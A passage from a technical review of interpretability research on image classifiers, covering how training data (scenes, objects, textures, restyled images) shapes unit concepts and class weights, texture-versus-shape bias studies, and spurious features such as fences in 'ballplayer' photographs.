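The network trained on scenes has more object detectors, although it was trained without object labels. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because objects help distinguish one scene from another. A bedroom and a kitchen both have walls and a floor, but the bedroom has a bed and the kitchen has a stove. The bed can be almost anywhere in the room, and the same "bed" unit also helps recognize hotel rooms and youth hostels. A network trained to name objects relies on smaller parts, such as muzzles and fur. These parts have a fairly fixed arrangement, so many ways of dividing a dog into parts would work equally well, and the network may learn parts that people have no names for.

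They supported this with two kinds of evidence. For the first, they started from a photograph that the scene network classified correctly and repeatedly removed whichever object lowered the correct class's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. The last version it classified correctly contained roughly the minimum it needed. For bedrooms, this included the bed in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. For bookstores, it included a bookcase in 96% of cases, and for art galleries, paintings in 81%. This method tests how the network as a whole depends on objects, but not what role any individual unit plays.

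The other evidence is that an object's usefulness for telling scene classes apart explains how many units it gets better than its frequency does. Using 8,220 fully annotated SUN photographs, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of units for each object and how often the object appears. They also counted the scene classes for which each object was the most informative, and the correlation between this count and the number of units was 0.84. This fits the way training changes weights, since an object that is equally common in every class does not help reduce the classifier's errors.

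Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, later found that objects are often no easier to learn than the scenes that contain them. This seems to contradict the account, because if a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets, toilets should be easier to learn than bathrooms. They trained linear classifiers to detect labelled concepts from the features of a ResNet-18 and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. The score was 39.9% for toilets and 18.8% for showers, but 43.3% for the scene class "bathroom". The median was 7.6% across all concepts in Broden, the annotated collection used by Network Dissection, compared with 37.5% across the classes of Places365.

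But the comparison favours the classes. Their scores come from a network trained on Places365, which has nearly 5,000 photographs per class, whereas Broden has an average of 491 images per object concept. A "toilet" unit can also help the network recognise bathrooms by responding only to clearly visible toilets, even if it misses others. The result is a good reason to doubt that the network reliably detects every object on a class's list of concepts, but it isn't strong evidence against the 2014 explanation.

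That explanation isn't meant to cover the whole layer. In the scene network, 115 of the layer's units don't detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether these are incompletely trained or represent scenes by texture or parts.

### Counting concepts in other networks

Network Dissection labels units automatically, so researchers could repeat the comparison on networks too large to label by hand. Bau and colleagues counted *unique detectors*, the different concepts for which the last convolutional layer has at least one detector. Training on Places produced more of them than training on ImageNet. The journal version reports the same result for AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161.

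Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the gap between scene and object networks. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet on Places205 three more times with different random seeds, the number of detectors hardly changed. Layer size can't explain the gap either, because each comparison uses one architecture. Size does matter between architectures, since a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. ResNet had the most unique detectors, but VGG had the most per unit.

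Widening the last convolutional layer adds unique detectors only up to a point. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet on Places365 with average pooling and one linear layer. Tripling the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more unique detectors, but increasing it to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more. They suggest that only a limited number of separate concepts may help to classify scenes, or that AlexNet may be unable to separate any more.

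A network with more unique object detectors isn't better for every purpose. The ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet has fewer of them than the one trained on Places365, but its features gave the best results on some collections of object photographs. Networks trained on Places did better on scene collections. A few units that distinguish kinds of fur may be more useful for reading the class weights of dog breeds than a hundred units that detect furniture.

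### Training without class labels

Self-supervised networks are trained without class labels, on tasks built from the images themselves, such as reassembling a picture cut into pieces, putting video frames in order, or predicting the sound that accompanies a scene. Zhou and colleagues dissected 12 such networks, nearly all based on AlexNet. These networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors, and none had as many unique detectors as the network trained on Places365.

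The task seems to influence the exceptions. The network that predicted sounds had some units for people and cars, which make noise. A network trained to caption photographs, using sentences instead of class labels as supervision, had many object detectors.

A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour units. The simpler explanation is that it receives grey images, and a unit can't respond to red if red and green reach it as the same shade of grey. Zhou and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that units represent the concepts a task requires, but this task is about colour, so by that reasoning one might expect more colour units. The result shows that the input limits what units can detect, but it is weak evidence about the influence of the task.

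The early results on texture don't hold for self-supervision in general. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *UniMoCo*, trained ResNet-50 on the same ImageNet photographs with 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of the labels. Their contrastive method trains the network to give similar features to two altered copies of one photograph and different features to other photographs. Where labels are available, it also treats photographs of the same class as matching. With no labels, the network had more detectors in its last convolutional layer than a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way with all the labels. As labels were added to the contrastive training, the total number of detectors rose, but the number of unique detectors peaked at 10%.

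These counts include every type of concept, so they don't show how many of the detectors are for objects. They show that the training method can matter as much as the labels. The photographs were the same throughout, and the contrastive network with all the labels also had more detectors than the ordinary one. *Network Dissection*'s comparison of Places and ImageNet is informative partly because it keeps the training method fixed.

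Later studies also found differences between self-supervised methods. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) found that methods that cluster images during training generally have features closer to human concepts than other methods with similar classification accuracy. In *From Colors to Classes* (2025), Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues labelled the neurons of four vision transformers. In the one trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, nearly half of the labelled neurons in the middle layers responded to textures and materials, a larger share than in the other three.

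### Moving a network from one collection to the other

Fine-tuning lets researchers follow a single unit as the training images change. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365 and a Places365-trained AlexNet on ImageNet. They labelled all 256 units in the last convolutional layer before and after fine-tuning.

Slightly more than half of the units kept their concept, 139 when the network moved from ImageNet to Places and 135 in the other direction. The changes generally suited the new classes. Unit 15 in the ImageNet network first responded to white dogs, then to waterfalls after training on Places. Two other dog units became units for horses and cows, which appear in scene classes such as "pasture" and "corral". In the network that moved to ImageNet, several units became dog detectors.

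Most of the units that changed took on a concept that resembled their old one. Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 units that changed during fine-tuning from ImageNet to Places by what the old and new concepts had in common. The similarity was shape in 47 cases, texture in 31 and colour in 18. Another 13 units moved to a similar type of object, and only eight showed no clear similarity. The white-dog unit was labelled "white" and "crystalline" before it became a waterfall detector. Adapting a unit that already responded to something white may have been easier than building a waterfall detector from scratch. The fine-tuned networks reached almost the same accuracy as networks trained from scratch, but in less time.

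The figure of 139 is only a rough measure of how many units stayed the same. If two concepts have almost the same IoU for a unit, a tiny change in the unit can switch its label from one to the other. A unit can also keep the label "dog" while switching from one kind of dog to another. Judging how much of the change is due to the new images would require knowing how many labels change when training continues on the old ones.

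Comparing class weights before and after fine-tuning requires labelling the units again, because fine-tuning can change what a unit detects. Suppose unit 15 of a network with a linear last layer was labelled "white dogs" before fine-tuning and then gained a large weight for "canyon". A reader who relied on the old label would conclude that white dogs count as evidence for canyons.

Fine-tuning on a narrower collection seems to reduce the variety of concepts a network represents. Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned three vision transformers on 200 bird species and, separately, on eight types of blood cell. In both cases, the later layers represented fewer concepts afterwards. After training on blood cells, more neurons responded to colours and textures and fewer to objects, animals and plants. After training on birds, the share of neurons responding to colours rose, but the share responding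 to animals and plants rose only slightly. One of the three transformers, DINOv2, hardly changed when trained on birds and still had the highest accuracy on them, 87%. How much units change thus depends on both the new images and what the network could already do.

### A network trained on one child's view

ImageNet and Places both consist of selected photographs. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) examined a network trained instead on about 600,000 video frames from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network, a ResNet variant named ResNeXt-50, learned to match the frames with what adults said to the child at the time. Ke and colleagues compared it with a ResNeXt-50 trained on ImageNet.

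The result resembles what Zhou and colleagues saw in 2014. In the early layers, the two networks had similar responses and a similar number of colour concepts. The deeper layers differed sharply, and the child's network had fewer concepts there, especially for objects and scenes. This could be because daily life in a few rooms offers less variety than 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Matching pictures with speech is also a different task from classification, so the images may not be the only cause. A third network, with the same architecture and trained on the same child's video but without the speech, helps separate the effects of the images and the task. Ke and colleagues tested each network by choosing the unit whose label best matched a word such as "rug" and checking which of four pictures activated it most. The network trained with speech was right 77.8% of the time, the one trained without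 speech 77.7%, and the ImageNet network 91.9%. This suggests that the video is the main cause of the gap, although networks with equal scores can still have different units.

Most comparisons of newer models can't separate the effect of the training images from that of the training method. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found features for converging perspective lines and tilted views in DINOv2 that have no counterpart in SigLIP, a model trained on images with text. The paper attributes this to DINOv2's training method, which rewards consistent features across different crops of a picture, but the two models also learned from different images. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) includes a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and another trained on Places365, but it compares how models arrange whole images by similarity, not what their units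 detect.

### Do the test images favour scenes?

All the automatic counts depend on the images used to label the units, and Broden may suit Places networks better than ImageNet networks. Its labels for 468 kinds of scene all come from ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes that also supplies some of its object labels. A unit that responds to kitchens can therefore get a matching label, while a unit that responds to one breed of dog can at best match "dog", perhaps with too low an IoU to count. Counting *unique* concepts adds to the problem, because 15 dog units count once even if each responds to a different kind of dog. It also lowers the scene network's count, since its 15 building units count once too.

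Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much units' labels depend on the images used to assign them. They labelled the units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 twice, using two parts of Broden, first ADE20K and then Pascal, in which animals and vehicles are more common. In the last layer, 123 units passed the IoU threshold with both datasets. Of these, 60 had very different labels according to the paper's main text, and 69 according to its full table.

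| Unit | Label from ADE20K | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.08 | potted plant | 0.19 |
| 318 | computer | 0.08 | TV | 0.25 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.07 | horse | 0.17 |
| 257 | tent | 0.04 | bus | 0.28 |

The first two disagreements are harmless, but the last two would change how anyone reads a class weight. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the 69 units respond to both of their concepts, as unit 239 might to pool tables and horses, and found that only seven passed the threshold for both. Differences in what the pictures contain probably explain part of the disagreement. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images.

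The concepts listed for a class also changed with the labelled dataset, even when the network stayed the same. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a linear classifier that predicts the network's answer from the concepts people had labelled in each image. The main concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with ADE20K, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how closely ADE20K and Pascal resemble Places365, the photographs the network was trained on. They retrained the network's last layer on each set to reproduce the original predictions, and it did so for 75.7% of ADE20K images and 63.7% of Pascal images. ADE20K is therefore somewhat closer to Places365, which is consistent with the objection. But nine of the ten units they present as examples have a higher IoU with Pascal, so closeness doesn't automatically produce higher scores.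 IoU also depends on how much of the picture a concept covers, so these scores can't show which set describes the units better.

Because they tested only a scene classifier, their results cast doubt on the ranking of Places above ImageNet but don't overturn it. The best independent support for the ranking comes from the 2014 study. Its workers could use any words they liked, and the pictures came in roughly equal numbers from ImageNet and SUN, yet the scene network still had more object units. Two methods with different weaknesses therefore agree on the ranking for AlexNet, but only Broden supports it for the deeper architectures, so the evidence doesn't establish that Places makes units easier to interpret in general.

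A direct test would be to dissect both networks with ADE20K and Pascal separately and see whether the Places network stays ahead on each. La Rosa and Gilpin's method uses a segmentation model to mark any concept the user names, so it would also allow a test on ImageNet's own photographs with words for dog breeds. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes labeling each unit many times on random resamples of the test images and reporting a set of possible concepts instead of one. This reveals labels that depend on a handful of images, but it can't show that a "pool table" unit responds to horses if the test images include no horses.

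## What changes when the training images are textures or are restyled?

Networks trained on scenes and on objects differ mainly in what their deeper units respond to. The training images may also affect how much weight a classifier gives to each layer. NeuroView makes it possible to check this, because every unit in every layer has its own class weights. Barberan and colleagues trained NeuroView networks on scenes, textures, restyled scenes and sounds, then plotted the weights of one or two classes from each, with the units in order from the first layer to the last.

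### Ballrooms and aluminium foil

In the VGG11 version trained on Places10, the larger weights for "ballroom" belong to units in the deep layers. In the same design trained on 64 texture classes, the weights for "aluminium foil" are distributed differently, and Barberan and colleagues conclude that the last convolutional layer no longer has priority. The texture network reaches 99.3% accuracy, compared with 96.8% for a standard VGG11.

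The conclusion is plausible. Recognising a ballroom requires detecting large structures such as chandeliers and a dance floor, which only deep units cover. Foil looks much the same in every small patch, so an early unit that covers only a few pixels could already recognise much of it.

But the plots don't establish that the images caused the difference, because the two networks also seem to pool differently. In the paper's list of accuracies, the Places10 network takes the maximum of each unit's codes and the texture network takes the average. Nearly every photograph of a room or a landscape contains a vertical edge, so the maximum of a first-layer edge unit is probably high for all ten scenes and hardly helps to tell them apart, while its average still varies with the number of edges. Maximum pooling could therefore move weight into the deep layers whatever the photographs show. The AlexNet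 version is consistent with this, since it uses average pooling and some of its higher "ballroom" weights lie outside the last layer after training on Places10.

The two collections differ in number of classes and images as well as in subject. A class weight compares its class with the others on the list, and there are nine others in Places10 but 63 in the texture collection. Ten classes of Places365 have about 49,000 training photographs, while the whole texture collection has 8,674 images. The weights also have different scales. The marks beside the "ballroom" plot are at plus and minus 2.5, and those beside the "aluminium foil" plot are at half a unit. Barberan and colleagues show one class per collection here and report no repeated runs.

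Their experiment with sound gives an idea of how much the weights can differ between classes. They used UrbanSound8k, a collection of recordings in ten classes, and turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. The NeuroView AlexNet reached 74.3% accuracy, against 73.1% for the standard one. For both of the classes they plotted, most of the large positive weights were in the last two convolutional layers. But one class had negative weights on first-layer units, while the other clearly lacked negative weights in the first three layers. This is the cleanest of the comparisons because the two classes share a network, a training set and a scale. If two classes from one collection can differ this much, "ballroom" and "aluminium foil" might differ simply because they are different classes.

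### Where the texture images come from

The texture collection's history matters for reading its early-layer weights. Huang and colleagues assembled it to prepare networks for inspecting factory products, because pictures of surface defects are scarce. They merged three public sets and resized every image to 331 × 331 pixels. *Textures Dataset* (Ullah, 2022) lists the same three sources for a later release.

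| Source | Classes | Images | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | 11 | 3,194 | about 290 |
| Kylberg | 28 | 4,480 | 160 |
| UIUC | 25 | 1,000 | 40 |

Images from the same source share a distinctive look. According to *Kylberg Texture Dataset v. 1.0*, every patch in that set has the same average brightness, 127 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the same contrast. An early unit that responds to overall brightness can therefore help separate Kylberg's 28 classes from the other 36 without recognising any material. Some of the weight on early layers may reflect how the three research groups prepared their files.

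If Barberan and colleagues split the merged collection the way Huang and colleagues did, part of their 99.3% accuracy measures how well the network recognises samples it has already seen. Huang and colleagues divided the patches at random into training and validation halves. Kylberg's file names show that the 160 patches of each class come from only four original samples, so patches of the same piece of cloth ended up in both halves.

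### Ten added styles

For the second comparison, Barberan and colleagues changed the appearance of the scenes with style transfer, which alters a photograph until the statistics of its colours and small patterns match those of another picture, such as a painting, while the layout stays recognisable. They added copies of the Places10 photographs in ten random styles to the original set and trained the NeuroView AlexNet on the enlarged dataset.

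Adding the styles hardly changed accuracy, which was 89.3% with them and 89.6% without, but it changed the weights a great deal. The scale beside the "ballroom" plot has marks at ±0.5 for the plain network and ±10 for the restyled one. In the restyled network, the strongest negative weights belong to early layers. Bau and colleagues had found that early units tend to match colours and textures, so Barberan and colleagues present the negative weights as a view of what happens inside networks that have an "aversion to textures".

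This comparison is better than the one between ballrooms and foil because the architecture, pooling, classes and plotted class stay the same. But if Barberan and colleagues kept the number of passes through the images constant, the network trained on the enlarged collection took many more training steps. A classifier that already gets most training images right can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its weights, so longer training alone could explain part of the twentyfold difference in scale. It wouldn't explain why the negative weights are concentrated in the early layers, but a raw weight is a poor measure of how much a layer matters.

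### Measuring each layer's share

A sounder comparison would use every class and give each layer a share of the total weight. For each unit $j$, one first subtracts its average weight over the classes, $\bar w_j$, and multiplies the result by $\sigma_j$, the standard deviation of the unit's pooled code over the images. The share of layer $\ell$ is then

$$P_\ell=\frac{\sum_c\sum_{j\in \ell}|w_{cj}-\bar w_j|\,\sigma_j}{\sum_c\sum_{j}|w_{cj}-\bar w_j|\,\sigma_j}$$

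where the lower sum runs over the units of all layers. The shares add up to 1, so a network whose weights are all 20 times larger gets the same shares.

The standard deviation matters here because a first-layer unit's average over the picture may be nearly the same for every scene. Such a unit can have a large weight and still barely change the logit from scene to scene.

Layers also differ in size. The first layer of VGG11 has 64 of the 2,752 units, or 2.3%, while each of the last four has 18.6%. If the first layer had 7% of the standardised weight, that would be a small share, but three times its share of the units.

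To isolate the effect of the images, both networks should use the same pooling and the same number of training images and steps. One could draw ten texture classes at random to match the ten scenes, and repeat the draw. Each network also needs several training runs from different random starting values. A difference in shares between textures and scenes would mean little unless it were clearly larger than the differences between runs on the same images.

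Even a fair share can mislead when units cancel each other out. Two nearly identical early units with weights of +5 and −5 add a lot to their layer's share but together hardly affect the logit. To measure the direct effect of the whole layer, one can replace all its codes with their averages in the classifier only, leave the later layers untouched, and see how much accuracy falls.

### Letting each task choose its layers

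Head2Toe, which selects values from all layers of a frozen ImageNet network, comes closer to such a comparison than NeuroView does. The units are the same for every task, so any difference in the selection comes from the task. Evci and colleagues scored value $i$ by

$$s_i=\sqrt{\sum_c w_{ci}^2}$$

and used the sum of these scores as the training penalty, which pushes all the class weights of an unhelpful value towards zero together. They warn that the score reflects importance only if all the values have the same range, which is why they rescaled the layers first.

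The tasks included the Describable Textures Dataset, which has 47 classes, and the scene collection SUN397. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer with 1,000 training images per task.

| Network | Values used | Textures | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Last layer | 67.8% | 34.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Selected from all layers | 67.6% | 32.9% |
| Vision transformer | Last layer | 53.6% | 32.3% |
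| Vision transformer | Selected from all layers | 64.5% | 35.1% |

In the ResNet-50, adding earlier layers didn't help with textures at all. Evci and colleagues group textures and scenes together as natural-image tasks, and for this group both networks used later layers more often. They used early layers mainly for tasks far from ImageNet, such as judging distances in computer-generated scenes of simple blocks. So a texture classifier doesn't necessarily rely on early layers. Whether the deep units already hold the information seems to matter more, and after training on ImageNet they evidently hold plenty about texture. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the same 1,000 texture images reached only 23.0%.

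This is consistent with the NeuroView plots, because NeuroView learns its units from the texture images. Training doesn't push a deep unit to learn features that the classifier can already get directly from an early unit.

The layer choices of the two tasks aren't strictly comparable either. For textures, the procedure settled on a pool of 1.7 million values and kept about 8,500. For scenes, it used a pool of about 30,000 and kept about 3,000, and the largest pool exceeded the available memory. In a separate experiment with equal conditions, Evci and colleagues kept 2,048 of 29,800 values for every task. Most pairs of tasks shared less than 20% of their selected values, compared with about 7% expected from random selection. Two tasks can thus rely on the same layers but use largely different units, and comparing layer shares would not reveal this difference.

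### Cats with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) gave Barberan and colleagues the idea that restyled images make networks avoid textures. The paper tested networks on pictures in which shape and texture conflict. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to give the shape of one object the surface of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified this picture as an Indian elephant with a probability of 64%.

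They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories, including bear, bottle, clock and truck, and showed them to people and networks. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, they calculated the share that matched the shape, now called the *shape bias*. The shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

To test whether the training images cause this, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet. It contains every ImageNet photograph once, repainted in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, so texture no longer helps identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, and AlexNet and VGG-16 changed similarly. The test pictures were made with a different style-transfer method from the training pictures, so the networks hadn't merely adapted to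 one method.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested how much class information small patches contain, using a modified ResNet-50 in which no unit can depend on more than 9 × 9 pixels of the picture. After training on ordinary ImageNet, it had the right class among its top five for 70.0% of photographs. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, it did so for only 10.0% of the restyled ones, compared with 79.0% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. Restyling therefore removes most of the class evidence that early units could contribute.

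Training on the restyled images alone lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on restyled and ordinary images together gives 74.6%, and a final round of training on ordinary ImageNet raises this to 76.7%. This pattern is consistent with the small drop in accuracy that Barberan and colleagues found in AlexNet when they added restyled images to the originals.

### Crops, blur and noise

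Texture bias can also be reduced without restyling the images. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of it to the usual practice of training on random crops of each photograph, some covering as little as 8% of the image. A small crop of a cat often contains fur but no outline. Using central crops instead raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4%. Combining larger crops with longer training and random colour changes, blur and noise raised it to 62.2%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%.

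Hermann and colleagues also trained networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, with one or the other as the correct answer. In the best-controlled version, the pictures were large letters made up of small copies of another letter, and AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to classify by shape when the labels depend on it.

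Their most useful result for reading class weights comes from linear classifiers they trained on single layers of frozen ImageNet networks to name either the shape or the texture of pictures in which the two conflict. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, these classifiers got the shape right for 77.9% of pictures and the texture for 65.6%, although AlexNet usually answers with the texture. Shape accuracy then declined through the fully connected layers. In ResNet-50, texture was easier to recover than shape just before the final pooling, at 80.9% against 66.2%, and shape accuracy also fell after pooling. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, likewise found most of the shape information in the last few layers of a network.

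A texture bias can thus come from how the later parts of a network use its units, even if the units respond to shape. NeuroView removes AlexNet's fully connected layers, where much of the shape information is lost. Its version of AlexNet may therefore depend less on texture than the standard one, even without restyled training images.

Shape bias is a poor measure of how well a network uses shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that names 80% and 20%. The score can also rise because the network has become worse at textures. In Hermann and colleagues' results, for example, AlexNet's shape bias rose from 28.2% to 37.5% with central crops, but the share of pictures it classified by shape rose only from 16.4% to 19.3%, while the share it classified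 by texture fell from 41.8% to 32.1%. If the texture share had stayed the same, the shape bias would have reached only about 31.6%.

Kim and colleagues also found that many of the pictures with conflicting shape and texture are hard to recognise. When all classes were allowed as answers instead of only the 16 categories, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks classified an average of 4% of the pictures by shape and 21% by texture. People agreed well about the shapes but poorly about the textures. The networks do favour texture in these pictures, but this is weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

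### Removing one cue at a time

A network might follow texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still need shape to recognise a normal photograph. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They removed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. They disrupted shape by shuffling square tiles of the photograph, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt the overall outline and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each network kept on 800 photographs from 16 categories.

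| | Without overall shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. They argue that the earlier test favoured texture because style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, background included, and often carries over pieces of shape. The two ResNet-50 rows have the same architecture, so the difference between them shows how much training matters.

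However, the figures of 80% and 28% don't reflect equal losses of texture and shape. Burgert and colleagues found that a filter with almost the same settings left about half of the texture, while shuffling 6 × 6 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates new edges where the tiles meet, which they acknowledge could harm a network for reasons other than the loss of shape.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, compared blur with a smooth distortion of the picture at settings that removed similar amounts of the separation between categories. To measure separation, they described each picture with a fixed set of measurements that doesn't come from a neural network, then divided the distance between categories by the spread of pictures within each category. If this ratio falls from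 4 to 3 after blurring, the blur has removed a quarter of the separation. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion, which reverses Burgert and colleagues' result.

Jiang and colleagues both replaced the shuffled tiles with a gentler distortion and matched the damage, so either change could have caused the reversal. Blur also weakens contours. In their check, it reduced one measure of shape to 57% of its original value, so some of the lost accuracy may come from lost edges. The matching also depends on the chosen measurements, which may miss the kinds of damage that affect a network. Together, these studies don't support ranking either texture or shape above the other for convolutional networks in general.

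There is much more agreement that the training images make a difference. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design from scratch on several kinds of image collection. The networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures relied on texture more than those trained on everyday photographs or medical images, and lost substantial accuracy in all five collections when the filter removed it. Classes such as fields and residential areas look like patterns from above. The medical networks generally depended more on colour, which is often used in diagnosis from pictures of skin or stained tissue.

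### What the restyled AlexNet may have learned

The distinction between texture and shape is less clear for scenes than for cats and elephants. A ballroom has no outline of its own, so its "shape" would have to mean the objects in it and their arrangement. Badlands, another Places10 class, are close to a texture. One would therefore expect restyling to affect the weights of these two classes differently, but Barberan and colleagues plotted only "ballroom" for the restyled network.

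Under the standard training rule, the changes to a unit's weights add up to zero over the classes. If an early unit's weight for "ballroom" falls by 8, its weights for the other nine scenes must rise by 8 in total. The colour or texture it responds to then counts against a ballroom and in favour of some other scene, so the negative early weights can't mean that texture in general counts against every scene.

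More likely, the early units correct for the added styles. Barberan and colleagues applied the styles to the whole collection, so a picture's style is unrelated to its class. For example, a late "chandelier" unit might also respond to the bright swirls of one style. An early unit that responds only to the swirls could cancel their effect on the "ballroom" score if it had a negative weight for that class. It would be a suppressor, like the unit that responded to patterned curtains. With only ten styles, a few dozen early units could make most of these corrections. Geirhos and colleagues drew on tens of thousands of paintings, which would make this solution much harder to learn. The experiment with 9 × 9 patches also supports this explanation, because early units can get little evidence about the class from restyled pictures, and large early weights would be surprising if their purpose were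 to provide that evidence.

One could test the two explanations by holding the early codes at their averages in the classifier alone and measuring accuracy separately on the original photographs and on restyled copies. If the early weights cancel styles, accuracy should fall mainly on the restyled copies. If they carry evidence about the scenes, accuracy should fall on the originals too.

Inspecting the restyled AlexNet's weights can't show whether it depends less on texture. Barberan and colleagues didn't test the network on conflicting cues or on photographs without texture. Applying Burgert and colleagues' filter at several strengths to the Places10 validation photographs would show whether the restyled network loses less accuracy than the plain one. It might still depend just as much on texture in ordinary photographs, because its training set included all the originals, in which texture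 remained a useful cue.

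## How do accidental patterns in the training data enter the class weights?

Photographs of baseball players often include a chain-link fence. The fence is a *spurious feature* of the ImageNet class "ballplayer", meaning that it often appears in the class's training images but isn't part of what defines the class. A unit that responds to fences can get a positive weight for the class because training favors any feature that helps predict the label.

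Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs in ten equally common classes. Fences appear in 60 of the 100 ballplayer photographs and in 45 of the other 900. The "fence" unit has a pooled value of 1 if there is a fence and 0 if there isn't. All weights start at zero, so every class starts with a probability of 10%. Each of the 60 ballplayers with a fence then raises the unit's "ballplayer" weight by 0.9 times the step size, and each of the 45 other fences lowers it by 0.1 times the step size. The total is 54 − 4.5 = 49.5 steps upwards. With $C$ equally common classes and a step size of $\eta$, the average first change per photograph is

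$$\Delta w_{ck}=\frac{\eta}{C}\bigl(\bar F_{k\mid c}-\bar F_k\bigr)$$

The difference in brackets, also used for centred contributions, is the unit's average response to the class minus its average response to all images. It doesn't depend on whether the pattern belongs to the object or on any other unit, so the fence weight starts to rise even if another unit already recognises ballplayers perfectly.

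Later changes to the fence unit's weight depend on the errors that remain. If the fence were the only evidence and there were no penalty on weights, training would settle on a ballplayer probability of 57% for photographs with a fence (60 of 105) and about 4% for the rest. A good "player" unit makes the fence less informative, but the fence still lowers the loss when the player is small or partly hidden. Only the 45 fence photographs from other classes reduce the weight, and their effect is strong only once the classifier starts to mistake them for ballplayers.

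### Asking people what the photographs share

Wong and colleagues searched for such patterns in an ordinary ResNet-50, once with its original last layer and once with a sparse classifier. For each version, they drew 1,000 pairs of classes that share a unit whose weight exceeds 5% of the largest weight for both classes. They then picked the three photographs from each class that activated the unit most.

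Five online workers looked at the six photographs and the two class names. They decided whether the photographs shared a pattern, described it, and judged for each class whether the pattern was part of the object or its surroundings. The second class helps narrow down the pattern, because three photographs of ballplayers might share caps, gloves and grass as well as a fence, but few of these would also appear in photographs of another class.

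Workers found a common pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse classifier, and called a smaller fraction of the patterns spurious. But they could only judge the patterns they recognised, so this isn't firm evidence that the sparse classifier relies less on surroundings.

The fence and water edits described earlier used patterns that workers in this study had called spurious. Wong and colleagues present the edited photographs as representative examples and give no success rate, so the edits show that a fence can be enough to change a prediction, but not how often this happens.

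Training a model to ignore a spurious feature can reverse the feature's effect instead of removing it. Wong and colleagues found this in a BERT model that an earlier group had trained to stop treating the names of religions and nationalities as signs of a toxic comment. The model now treated such words as evidence *against* toxicity. Adding "christianity" to comments that the sparse classifier had correctly labeled toxic changed the label to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases. With the model's original last layer, the same comments were labeled non-toxic in 62.2% of cases.

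*UNBOX* (2026) describes a way to audit a classifier without access to its weights or training images, by searching for generated pictures that the classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. For "baseball player", general signs of outdoor sport outweighed anything specific to baseball, and the classifier confused the class with others such as soccer.

### The five strongest units of each class

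Drawing pairs of classes at random can miss the units that matter most to a class. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, therefore ranked the units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 separately for each class. They averaged each unit's pooled value over the training images that the network assigned to the class, multiplied the average by the unit's weight for that class, and kept the top five units.

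Workers saw the five photographs that activated the unit most, each with a heat map and an altered copy that exaggerated whatever the unit responds to. Singla and Feizi criticise Wong and colleagues for not highlighting any region, because even photographs from different classes can have several things in common. A heat map alone isn't always enough to identify what the unit responds to. In one photograph it covered both a cougar and some wires, and only the exaggerated copy showed that the unit responds to the wires.

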